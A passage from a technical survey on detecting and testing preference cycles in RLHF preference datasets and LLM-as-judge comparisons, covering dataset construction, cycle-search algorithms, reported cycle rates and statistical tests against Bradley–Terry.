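Many developers use a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback that contains even less information. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that this version takes the response with the highest overall score for each prompt and pairs it with one of the other three at random. That leaves one pair per prompt, which cannot form a cycle.

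*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes cycles out of UltraFeedback's separate scores by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting test sets, of 216 to 363 cycles each, are useful for testing whether a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that any judge has cyclic preferences, because no judge made those choices.

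Pairs taken from a single ranked list, like pairs derived from scores, cannot form a preference cycle. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a study of reward models for role play, compares three ways of extracting pairs from a ranked list. Taking only neighbours gives a chain of comparisons, which has no loops. Taking all pairs from a list of four gives three independent loops, but every label still agrees with the list's order.

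When several people rank the same responses, their majority preferences can still form a Condorcet cycle, but the dataset's builders may merge the rankings before anyone checks for one. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), volunteers ranked responses, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the twenty-label example, it would accept A over B (18 to 2) and B over C (16 to 4), then skip C over A (11 to 9). The reward model would then train on A over C, the opposite of what the majority chose. For the three specialists from the previous section, all three majorities are two to one, so the rule's tie-breaking method would decide which preference is dropped. Anyone who still has the individual rankings can recover these cycles by recounting the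 majorities.

Collecting preferences by sorting can hide a cycle, because the rater may never make the comparison that would reveal it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) collect preferences about an agent's behaviour by inserting each new example into a sorted list. The rater makes only enough comparisons to place the example, and the algorithm infers the remaining labels. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the list already has A above B. If the rater compares C with B first, the rater picks B, C goes to the bottom, and the algorithm records A over C. If the rater compares C with A first, C goes to the top and the algorithm records C over B. Either way, one of the recorded labels is wrong, and the final ranking depends on which comparison came first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noisy preferences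 could be a problem for the method, but a stable cycle would remain hidden even if the answers had no noise.

Some preference pairs are labeled without anyone comparing the responses. For part of the preference data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. This resembles the design in the first section with one good and one bad generator, which Bradley–Terry fits by construction. An AI judge evaluates the responses for other pairs, but the developers always include responses from weaker models and use the worst response as the rejected one. They found this wide quality gap critical for useful training data, but it also excludes close contests, where cycles are most likely.

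Checking a dataset requires tracing where its labels came from and finding the point, if any, at which someone ranked the responses. Counting loops in the final file isn't enough. Some datasets pass this check. *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, collected comparisons that could conflict and searched them for cycles.

### Combining similar prompts

If each prompt has only one pair, loops built across prompts may not be real preference cycles. A might beat B in one record, something like B might beat something like C in a second record with a similar prompt, and something like C might beat something like A in a third. But these records may be answers to different questions. For example, a short, playful account of photosynthesis can be the better answer for a child and the worse one for a biology student. The responses have to match as well as the prompts. If each of the three links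 has an independent 80 per cent chance of being a fair match, all three are fair only about half the time.

Automatic matching does not settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were similar enough to pass a threshold. Two requests to explain photosynthesis could pass such a threshold and still call for different answers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which presents a method for auditing training data, uses a language model to judge whether similar records from the HH-RLHF preference dataset contradict each other. The model is told to report a contradiction only if one label is objectively wrong, and to ignore choices that are a matter of taste. That is a sensible way to look for labelling mistakes, but it would miss the cycle made by the three specialists, in which no label is wrong.

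Similar prompts are more useful for finding possible cycles to test. If three records seem to form a cycle, raters can compare all three pairs of the three responses under a single prompt.

### What to collect instead

Cost explains many of these designs. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the first dataset in the series, gives cost as the reason for having raters score each response separately. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, but the number of comparisons grows with its square, since $G$ responses form $G(G-1)/2$ pairs. However, a dataset needs more than these pairs to support the later steps.

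| What to collect | Cost | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs among the responses to a prompt | 6 comparisons for four responses, 28 for eight | Finding cycles and measuring how much of the preference data they make up |
| Both presentation orders | Twice as many comparisons: 12 or 56 | Ruling out cycles caused by order |
| Repeated labels | Multiplies the total by the number of repeats | Testing whether a cycle is more than noise |
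| Rater identity, with each rater labelling every pair in one sitting | No additional labels, but longer sessions | Telling one rater's cycle from a Condorcet cycle, and modelling raters separately |
| The deciding criterion and the version of the instructions | One more question per label, plus record-keeping | Separating the criteria or contexts behind a cycle |
| A tie option | None | Keeping forced guesses from forming cycles by chance |

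Recording the criterion matters because a single verdict can hide a trade-off. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of UltraFeedback's binarized pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the chosen response about 73 and 75 per cent of the time, while a scorer trained on safety agreed only 45 per cent of the time. Ties are also worth keeping in the audit data, even if the reward model will not train on them. Lambert notes that rating scales with an even number of points don't allow ties, so raters with no preference have to guess.

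If five raters compare each pair of responses in both orders, a prompt with four responses needs 60 labels, or ten per pair, and a prompt with eight needs 280. The larger set contains 56 triples instead of 4, which gives three times as many triples per label to check for cycles, but they all come from the same prompt, so four responses are better for estimating how many prompts have cycles. The number of repeats a test needs depends on how close the preferences are, which a later section covers.

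Few teams could afford 60 labels per prompt across a whole dataset, given that Lambert's example of a smaller labelling contract costs about $500,000, but a small audit is enough to decide whether cycles deserve more attention. Auditing 300 randomly chosen prompts at 60 labels each takes 18,000 labels. If none of the 300 has a cycle, one can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all prompts do, provided the labels would have revealed any cycle. If 30 have one, the true share is probably between 7 and 14 per cent. The responses should come from the same models as the training data, because a mix of strong and weak models will produce fewer close comparisons.

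Auditing an AI judge is much cheaper than auditing human raters. A team that already compares all pairs during training, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, can save the judge's verdict on each pair and search for cycles without collecting new labels. The verdicts have to be the judge's direct choices between two responses, because averaged scores form a ranking, which can't contain a cycle. The results apply only to that judge, so human raters need a separate audit.

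A sample is not enough to repair individual prompts, because it cannot show which of the remaining prompts have cycles. It is also not enough to train a model that can represent cycles, because such a model can learn cycles only from training data that contain loops.

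## Finding cycles and reporting how common they are

When the comparisons for a prompt form a loop, a computer can find every cycle almost instantly. It is harder to choose how to turn labels into arrows before the search and how to turn cycles into a percentage afterwards. Published cycle rates for AI judges range from under 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and these choices explain much of the variation.

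### Turning labels into arrows

The search works best with at most one arrow between any two responses, so the first step is to merge each pair's labels into a single majority arrow. After this step, the twenty-label example and the pooled labels of the three specialists produce the same graph. Merging discards the margins, so A's 18 to 2 win over B looks the same in the graph as C's 11 to 9 win over A, and someone has to test the weak arrows afterwards.

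The labels for each pair should be split evenly between the two presentation orders, and it helps to count each order separately before adding them up. If C beat A in 9 of the 10 labels where C came first and in 2 of the 10 where C came second, C still wins 11 to 9, but raters mostly picked whichever response they saw first. Swapping the order changes the winner mostly in close pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies, in both orders. The winner changed in 11 per cent of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95.

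Researchers treat ties and order-dependent answers in at least three ways. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws no arrow for a tie. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws arrows in both directions when the judge's answer changes with the order of the responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) runs each comparison twice in each order, averages the judge's probabilities, and counts the result as a tie if the average is between 0.475 and 0.525.

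When neither response in a pair is preferred, leaving out the arrow between them is the safest choice for finding cycles, because every remaining cycle then consists of actual preferences. This excludes some pairs from the search, so the results should include the share of pairs without an arrow.

### Searching a graph by hand

Suppose a judge has compared all ten pairs among five responses.

| Response | Beats | Wins |
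|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| B | C, D | 2 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | B | 1 |

The search finds strongly connected components, which are groups of responses where you can get from any response to any other by following arrows. If each pair has at most one arrow, a component with more than one response contains a cycle, because arrows lead from each member to every other and back. A response in a component by itself is not in any cycle.

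Liu's and Yu's groups both use Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm. It follows arrows as far as they go, numbers the responses as it reaches them, and records the lowest number that each one can get back to. Starting from A, it numbers A, B, C, D and E from 1 to 5. The only arrow out of E leads to B, so E can get back to 2, and so can C and D, which lead to E. B cannot get back to any number lower than its own, so B, C, D and E form one component. Nothing leads back to A, so A is a component by itself. The running time grows in proportion to the number of responses plus the number of arrows.

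The next step is to list the three-cycles inside the component. Two of its four triples are cycles: B over C over E over B, and B over D over E over B. There is also a cycle through all four responses. All three cycles use the arrow from E to B, so E against B is the first pair to label again. If new labels reverse the arrow, every cycle disappears and the ranking is A, B, C, D, E. Even if the new labels confirm it, the components still show that A ranks first, because A beats all four other responses.

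If every pair of responses has an arrow, looking for three-cycles is enough to tell whether there is any cycle. In a longer cycle, there is also an arrow between the first and third responses. If it runs from the third to the first, the first three responses form a three-cycle. If it runs the other way, skipping the second response gives a shorter cycle, and the argument repeats. Ties leave some pairs without an arrow, so a search of triples can miss a cycle that a component search would find. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D, there is a four-cycle but no three-cycle.

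The rule for order-dependent answers can determine whether the graph has cycles. Suppose the judge picks whichever of E and B comes first. The graph has no cycles if that pair gets no arrow, but with arrows both ways, E still leads back to B, so four of the five responses remain in one component.

### Counting three-cycles from win totals

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count three-cycles without listing them. If every pair has an arrow, a consistent triple has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a three-cycle has none. A response with $w$ wins is the top of $w(w-1)/2$ consistent triples, one for each pair of responses it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the three-cycles:

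$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The two sides are equal because the wins add up to the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. With three responses, the first term on the right is 2.5. In a cycle, each response wins once, so half the sum of the squared wins is 1.5 and the count is 1. In a ranking, the wins are 2, 1 and 0, so half the sum is 2.5 and the count is 0. The five-response graph gives $15 - 13 = 2$, matching the two three-cycles found by hand.

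Many studies convert the number of three-cycles into a "coefficient of consistency", which is one minus that number divided by its maximum, $(n^3-4n)/24$ for even $n$ and $(n^3-n)/24$ for odd $n$. *JEV versus LLMs* reports 639 three-cycles among the 82,160 triples formed by 80 responses (0.8 per cent), and a coefficient of 0.97. In another set of triples, the same model satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.4 per cent but the strong form in only 80.2 per cent, so a low cycle count can accompany a much larger departure from the Bradley–Terry model.

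Agreement between raters can't replace the coefficient. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), which applied the coefficient to people's judgements of distance, points out that people who share the same cycles can agree closely even though their choices are inconsistent.

The formula fails when some pairs are tied. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends it to ties, but the extension counts more than cycles. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the triple is inconsistent even though the preferences don't form a cycle. When ties are allowed, the three comparisons in a triple have 27 possible outcomes. Two are cycles, and another 12 are inconsistent only because of ties. Four responses can have at most two three-cycles, but with ties, all four of their triples can be inconsistent.

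The count is also weak evidence of whether a cycle is real. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a test based on the count had limited power to detect data that no set of scores fits, because the test checks triples one at a time.

### Choosing what to divide by

Three measures of cycle frequency are common, and they give different results even for a single graph. In the five-response graph, 2 of the 10 triples are cycles (20 per cent), 4 of the 5 responses are in a cyclic component (80 per cent), and the prompt counts as one prompt with a cycle.

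Each measure needs its own baseline, which is the rate a judge would produce by flipping a coin for every pair. For triples the baseline is 25 per cent however many responses there are, as it was for the raters with no preference in the first section. For prompts with four responses it is 62.5 per cent. Four responses have six pairs, which gives 64 possible graphs. Of these, 24 are rankings, one for each way of ordering the responses, and the other 40 contain a cycle.

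| Responses per prompt | Triples in a cycle | Prompts with any cycle | Responses in a cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 56% |
| 5 | 25% | 88% | 79% |
| 7 | 25% | 99.8% | 96% |

These figures assume no ties. If 8 per cent of pairs are tied, the baseline for prompts with four responses falls from 62.5 to about 53 per cent.

The share of triples that are cyclic is the easiest measure to compare across datasets, but it doesn't show how the cycles are spread across prompts. If 100 prompts have four responses each, 20 three-cycles make up 5 per cent of triples, whether 20 prompts have one cycle each or 10 prompts have two. The share of prompts with at least one cycle shows how many need attention, but it rises with the number of responses per prompt, which is why Liu and colleagues fix that number at four. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026)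 reports the average share of triples, the share of documents with at least one cycle, and the full distribution. Anyone auditing a preference dataset could report all three from the same comparisons.

### The reported rates

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on questions that need long answers, running each comparison three times and taking the majority verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, varying the order of the responses.

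| Study | Judge | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2; DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with any cycle among four responses; ties give no arrow | 5.0%; 8.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o; Llama-4-Scout; Gemini-2.5-flash | Three-cycles | 4.7%; 12.2%; 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B; Llama-3-8B | Samples with A over B and B over C, but not A over C | 7.6%; 10.8% |
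| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo; GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts with an inconsistent triple, including those with ties | 4.0–8.5%; 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, without the tie band | GPT-4-Turbo; GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same, with almost no ties | 0.2–2.9%; 0.2–2.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a cyclic component among seven; order-dependent answers give two-way arrows | 67.96% |

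The 67.96 per cent and the 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 measure different things. With seven responses, a judge that guessed separately in each presentation order would score nearly 100 per cent on Yu and colleagues' measure. A sensible judge can also score 100 per cent without a single cycle of clear preferences. Suppose it ranks seven responses correctly but cannot separate neighbours, so its answers for first against second, second against third, and so on flip with the presentation order. Its answers on the other 15 pairs are consistent, but the six two-way arrows connect every response to the one above it, so all seven fall into one component. Yu and colleagues leave out groups where every pair is tied, but that does not exclude this case. When they let the judge declare ties, its score rose to between 72 and 80 per cent, depending on the test set, and a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reached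 91 per cent on one set.

Xu and colleagues show how much ties can matter within one study. They compared responses from three models at a time on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard set of test prompts. With the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks several times less consistent as a judge than GPT-4-Turbo, but without it the two are about equal and few inconsistencies remain. The order of the responses affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Averaging the two orders pushed its probabilities towards one half, where the band turned them into ties.

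The cycle rate also depends on the responses being compared. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same pattern, and higher rates for weaker judges. Liu and colleagues used RewardBench 2, which gives each prompt one good response and three worse ones, so cycles are less likely than among four similar responses. A judge that always put the good response first and guessed among the other three would have a cycle in 25 per cent of prompts, compared with 62.5 per cent if it guessed every comparison. At most two of the four triples in a prompt can be cycles, so a rate of 5 to 9 per cent of prompts means that no more than about 4.5 per cent of triples were cycles.

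Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when one response wins its first two comparisons, since the third comparison can't then create a cycle. They don't say whether the denominator of the cycle rate for LFQA-HP-1M includes untestable triples. If it excludes both those triples and the ones where a response loses its first two comparisons, a judge guessing at random would have a cycle rate of 50 per cent instead of 25.

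The dataset has 1.3 million human preferences, but the paper doesn't report how often they form cycles. Much of the data can't be used to measure this because it comes from SHP-2, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, and preferences derived from scores cannot form a cycle.

The figures in the table all describe older models acting as judges, not human raters. If stronger judges do produce fewer cycles, current models would probably have lower rates on the same responses. But cycles are most common when responses are similar in quality, as they are when developers compare several good responses from one model.

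A leaderboard without cycles doesn't show that the labels for individual prompts are free of them. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. With one call per pair in a random order, they found at least one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Why a low rate can come from a bad judge

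A judge that always prefers the longer response produces no cycles, unless lengths are equal, and a judge that calls every pair a tie produces none either. A bias like the first judge's may explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's low cycle rate without the tie band. Xu and colleagues suspect that after they averaged out the effect of response order, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided the results and kept them consistent.

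Liu and colleagues provide evidence for the second. They gave one judge, Qwen3-32B, different instructions for the same task on RewardBench 2.

| Instructions | Prompts with a cycle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P2: detailed criteria, prefer clear winners | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| P3: safety first, prefer clear winners | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4: safety first, choose a tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| P5: short, prefer clear winners | 6.3% | 84.2% |

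The judge instructions that produced the fewest cycles also produced the least accurate judgments. P3 and P4 are the best comparison because they list the same criteria in the same order and differ mainly in how the judge should handle doubt. Telling the judge to prefer ties cut the cycle rate by more than half but also lowered accuracy by about five points. Each tie removes an arrow that could have completed a cycle, but it can also remove a correct answer.

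Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the scoring. The paper says that accuracy leaves out ties, but its algorithm counts every comparison and gives credit only when the judge names the better response, so a tie counts as a wrong answer. The lower accuracy did not visibly harm training. When Liu and colleagues used each response's share of wins as the reward, the model trained with P4 scored 51.6 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 50.2 to 51.2 for the others, a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs.

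Judges seldom declare ties unless the instructions encourage it. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, and the judges declared only 2 to 7 per cent of the pairs tied. When the judges scored each response separately, 85 to 93 per cent of the pairs got equal scores. Forced choices between equally good responses can easily produce label cycles, so some of the cycles that P4 removed may have been guesses whose removal lost little information.

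Reducing one kind of inconsistency can increase another. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering, the number of instructions for which the order of the responses never changed its preference rose from 217 to 301 out of 805. The number of inconsistent triples also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie band and from 23 to 47 without it. A team choosing between judges should therefore compare their cycle rates only at similar tie rates, and also check their accuracy on pairs where the better response is known.

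## Telling a real cycle from labelling noise

Showing that a label cycle reflects a population cycle usually takes far more labels per pair than preference datasets contain.

### How often noise alone makes a cycle

Suppose three responses have a true order, A over B over C, and each label is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The labels can form a cycle in two ways. A over B, B over C, C over A takes two right labels and one wrong one, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The reverse cycle takes one right label and two wrong ones, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$. Together they give

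$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

A judge with a consistent order produces a cycle in 16 per cent of triples if it labels each pair correctly with probability $p = 0.8$, and in about 5 per cent if $p = 0.95$. The 4.7 per cent that Jahan and colleagues report for GPT-4o could therefore come from such a judge getting one pair in twenty wrong, if their figure covers all triples.

The formula gives every pair the same error rate, although A against C should be the easiest comparison. If Bradley–Terry holds, and A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, then A beats C with probability 16/17, and the cycle rate falls to 7.5 per cent. More generally, under strong stochastic transitivity the rate is at most $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the larger of the A–B and B–C probabilities. So with one independent label per pair, noisy scores cannot produce cycles in more than 25 per cent of triples on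 average. The cycle rate expected from noise also rises as responses get closer in quality, so the similar rise that Xu and colleagues saw with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge is not evidence that its cycles were real.

With one label per pair, a population cycle in which each link has a two-thirds majority produces a label cycle only about twice as often as noise does at $p = 0.8$. Seeing a label cycle therefore only about doubles the odds that the population has a cycle. Taking the majority of several labels per pair separates the two cases better.

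| Labels per pair | No preference | True order, labels 80% right | Population cycle, links at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% | 42% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| 15 | 25% | 0.4% | 76% |

The cycle rate for equally good responses stays at 25 per cent however many labels raters give, because an odd number of labels always produces a majority. A majority cycle alone therefore does not prove that the preference cycle is real, and one also has to check the margins.

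### How many labels a real cycle takes

Take one link of the two-thirds cycle, C over A. The null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject, is that raters choose C no more than half the time. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level puts its cut-off 1.645 standard errors above one half. To pass the test 80 per cent of the time (a "power" of 80 per cent), the true share must lie 0.842 standard errors above the cut-off. The number of labels that meets both requirements is

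$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} + 0.842\sqrt{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}}{\tfrac23-\tfrac12}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.822+0.397}{0.167}\right)^2 \approx 54.$$

A cycle needs all three links, so each must pass its own test. The cut-off for each test can stay the same, because a false link passes at most 5 per cent of the time, and a cycle containing one therefore passes all three tests at most 5 per cent of the time. Power falls, however, because three independent tests with 80 per cent power all succeed only 51 per cent of the time. For 80 per cent overall, each test needs a power of $0.8^{1/3}$, about 93 per cent. This replaces 0.842 with 1.463 in the formula for $n$ and raises $n$ to 83 labels per link, or 249 for three responses to one prompt. These figures use a normal approximation, whereas exact binomial calculations give about 58 labels for a single link and 87 for each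 link in a cycle, because the cut-off has to be a whole number of labels.

Stronger cycles take far fewer labels to establish. With links at 80 per cent, about 23 labels per pair are enough, but with links at 60 per cent it takes about 240. The links of a three-response Condorcet cycle average at most two thirds, so establishing one takes roughly 83 labels per pair at best.

The audit design with ten labels per pair falls well short of this. A link passes only if at least nine labels agree. If each preference in a three-way cycle holds two-thirds of the time, all three links would pass about once in 900 attempts. Such an audit can estimate how common label cycles are, but it can hardly ever confirm a particular cycle of this strength.

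### Twenty labels per pair, tested twice

The twenty-label example does not establish a cycle, because the data strongly support only two of its three preferences, A over B (18 to 2) and B over C (16 to 4). If raters had no preference, a result at least as lopsided in the same direction would occur about 2 times in 10,000 for A over B and 6 times in 1,000 for B over C. For C over A, a result of 11 to 9 or better would occur 41 per cent of the time.

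Now test whether Bradley–Terry fits. The best-fitting scores imply that raters prefer A to B 65 per cent of the time, B to C 55 per cent and A to C 70 per cent. The recorded shares are 90, 80 and 45 per cent. The standard measure of the gap is the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that matches every share exactly and the best Bradley–Terry model:

$$G^2 = 2\sum \text{observed} \times \log\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} \approx 17.3.$$

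The sum runs over all six counts. Three shares minus two free score gaps leaves one degree of freedom, the same as the number of independent loops. The 5 per cent cut-off is 3.84, and a deviance of 17.3 or more would occur about 3 times in 100,000 if Bradley–Terry were true. As a quick check, the log-odds around the loop add up to $\log 9 + \log 4 + \log(11/9) = 3.78$, with a standard error of 1.03. This is 3.7 standard errors from zero, the value under Bradley–Terry.

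The two results are compatible because labels can rule out Bradley–Terry without establishing a cycle. A cycle is only as certain as its least certain preference, and here the labels for A against C are split almost evenly. Bradley–Terry fails whether the true share for A over C is 45 or 55 per cent, because the other two counts require 97 per cent. Misfit also takes fewer labels to detect. For the two-thirds cycle, an 80 per cent chance of rejecting Bradley–Terry requires about 24 labels per pair, compared with 83 for the same chance of establishing the cycle.

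The loop's total of 2.25 exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2, but with a standard error of 0.16, the one-sided p-value is about 0.06. So these labels are enough to rule out a Bradley–Terry reward but not quite enough to rule out a mixture of consistent raters, and they don't show whether the majority preference is cyclic.

### No proven cycle is not the same as a good fit

Preferences can follow a strict order and still be far from any that scores could produce. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that such cases exist for every number of items from four up, whatever increasing curve converts score differences to probabilities. Its example has four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and the more economical cars are also more comfortable. Buyers always choose the more economical car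 if the two differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. They prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 every time.

No one's preferences form a cycle here, but no set of scores fits the win rates. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both makes the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the rates are 7/8 and 1.

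Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, found a similar split in real data. They asked people which of two faces they liked better, for all 190 pairs among 20 faces, and analysed the answers of 196 people. Only 2 of the 1,140 triples violated weak stochastic transitivity, no more than chance would explain (p = 0.53), so a search for majority cycles would have found almost nothing wrong. Bradley–Terry still failed to fit the pooled data (deviance 225.3 on 171 degrees of freedom, p = 0.003), though it fitted men's and women's answers separately.

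### What each test takes as its null hypothesis

A researcher keeps the null hypothesis until the data make it implausible, so with few labels the result depends largely on the choice of null. The common tests differ more in their null hypotheses than in their calculations.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | Twenty-label example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall–Smith | The rater chooses at random on every pair | The rater is not just guessing | Cannot reject with three responses |
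| Three binomial tests | At least one link of the cycle is no better than even | A population cycle | Not rejected, p = 0.41 |
| Conventional transitivity test | Weak stochastic transitivity holds | It fails | Not rejected |
| Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test | Weak stochastic transitivity fails | It holds, so there is no population cycle | Not rejected, statistic 0 |
| Bradley–Terry deviance | Some set of scores gives every probability | Bradley–Terry does not fit | Rejected, deviance 17.3 |
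| Singh and Davidov's tests | Score differences explain every preference strength | A cyclic part, with or without a cycle | Designed for numeric judgements |

The **Kendall–Smith test** compares the number of three-cycles with the number expected from random choices. It suits data from one rater who has compared every pair once, and it is good at detecting guessing. In Kattner and Gast's experiment with 20 paintings, the number expected from random choices was 285. Participants averaged 39, and the researchers excluded one person who had 279. But a rater can pass with dozens of real cycles, because passing only requires having fewer cycles than random choices would produce.

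The test is also useless for the small sets of responses in most preference data. Random choices among four responses produce a perfect ranking 37.5 per cent of the time, so the test cannot distinguish even a perfectly consistent rater from one who is guessing. With six responses the figure is 2.2 per cent, so six is the minimum for a test at the 5 per cent level. R Documentation's *circular*, the manual page for a standard implementation, warns that the usual chi-square approximation may be wrong with fewer than eight items.

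Rahul Singh and Ori Davidov's *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* presents a lack-of-fit test for numeric judgements, such as "A is better by 3 points". The test fits scores by least squares, squares the gap between each pair's average judgement and its score difference, and adds up the squares, weighted by the number of judgements. If the graph of compared pairs has no loops, the scores fit perfectly and the total is zero. In a simulation with 30 items, ten judgements per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, the test detected the misfit 82 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a test that counted three-cycles.

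The test is weaker when some pairs have many more judgements than others. When most pairs had two or three judgements and a few had ten or more, it found a single cyclic triple only 11 per cent of the time. Restricting the test to the well-covered pairs raised this to 68 per cent, but Singh and Davidov had placed the cycle among those pairs. It is therefore better to collect repeated labels on all three pairs of a triple, since extra labels on scattered pairs add little.

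Cycles are harder to tell from noise in sparse graphs, where each pair is judged at most once. Without repeated judgements, the noise can't be estimated directly, so misfit and noise look the same. Singh and Davidov have the analyst name a small group of suspect items in advance. The other items supply the noise estimate, and the test asks whether the misfit is larger within the suspect group. With six suspects and half of all pairs compared, the test detected cycles 42 to 55 per cent of the time. The suspects must form enough triangles of compared pairs, and Singh and Davidov concede that finding them may be as hard as the original problem. This setting is more like a leaderboard with many models than a prompt with four responses.

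Singh and Davidov sketch a version of the test for Bradley–Terry, but they don't find it fully satisfactory because it ignores the binary nature of the labels. They also point out that a rejection does not necessarily mean preferences are intransitive, since a cyclic part creates a cycle only when it is large enough to outweigh the scores.

**Tests for binary labels.** Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give a test for binary labels that covers Bradley–Terry and other curves. They fit scores on half of each pair's labels, then estimate how far the other half lies from the fitted probabilities, correcting for sampling noise. A pair contributes only if it has at least two labels in the second half, so the test can't use data with one label per pair. They set the cut-off by simulating many datasets from random scores, with the same label counts,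 and taking the value that 5 per cent of them exceed.

When the test was run on repeated random splits of human votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, about 10 per cent of splits exceeded the cut-off with few models, and about 60 per cent did with 21 models. An earlier paper, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024), helps explain why departures from the model are easier to detect in larger sets. When all pairs have labels, the smallest average departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, for $n$ items and $k$ labels per pair, so quadrupling either $n$ or $k$ halves it.

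Simulated cut-offs matter most when there are few labels. With one label on each of three pairs, a cycle has a deviance of $6\log 2$, about 4.16. This exceeds the chi-square cut-off of 3.84, so a test using that cut-off would reject Bradley–Terry for every such cycle, although equally good responses produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues hold that any claim of intransitive preferences "requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". The conventional test follows this rule by taking transitivity as the null hypothesis. In the twenty-label example, the closest transitive model changes only the rate of preferring C over A, from 55 to 50 per cent. The resulting likelihood-ratio statistic is 0.20, far too small to reject transitivity.

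That result does not show that the raters are transitive, and Toyoda reverses the hypotheses to make such a finding possible. Go round the loop and measure how far each link's share $x$ lies from one half:

$$D(x) = 2n\,[\,x\log 2x + (1-x)\log(2-2x)\,].$$

For three responses, the test statistic is the smaller of two totals, the sum of $D$ over the links below one half and the sum over the links above. With more than three responses, it is the smallest such value over all triples. A statistic above 4.23 rejects the null at the 5 per cent level in favour of weak stochastic transitivity. The cut-off is the same for any number of responses because every triple has to exceed it.

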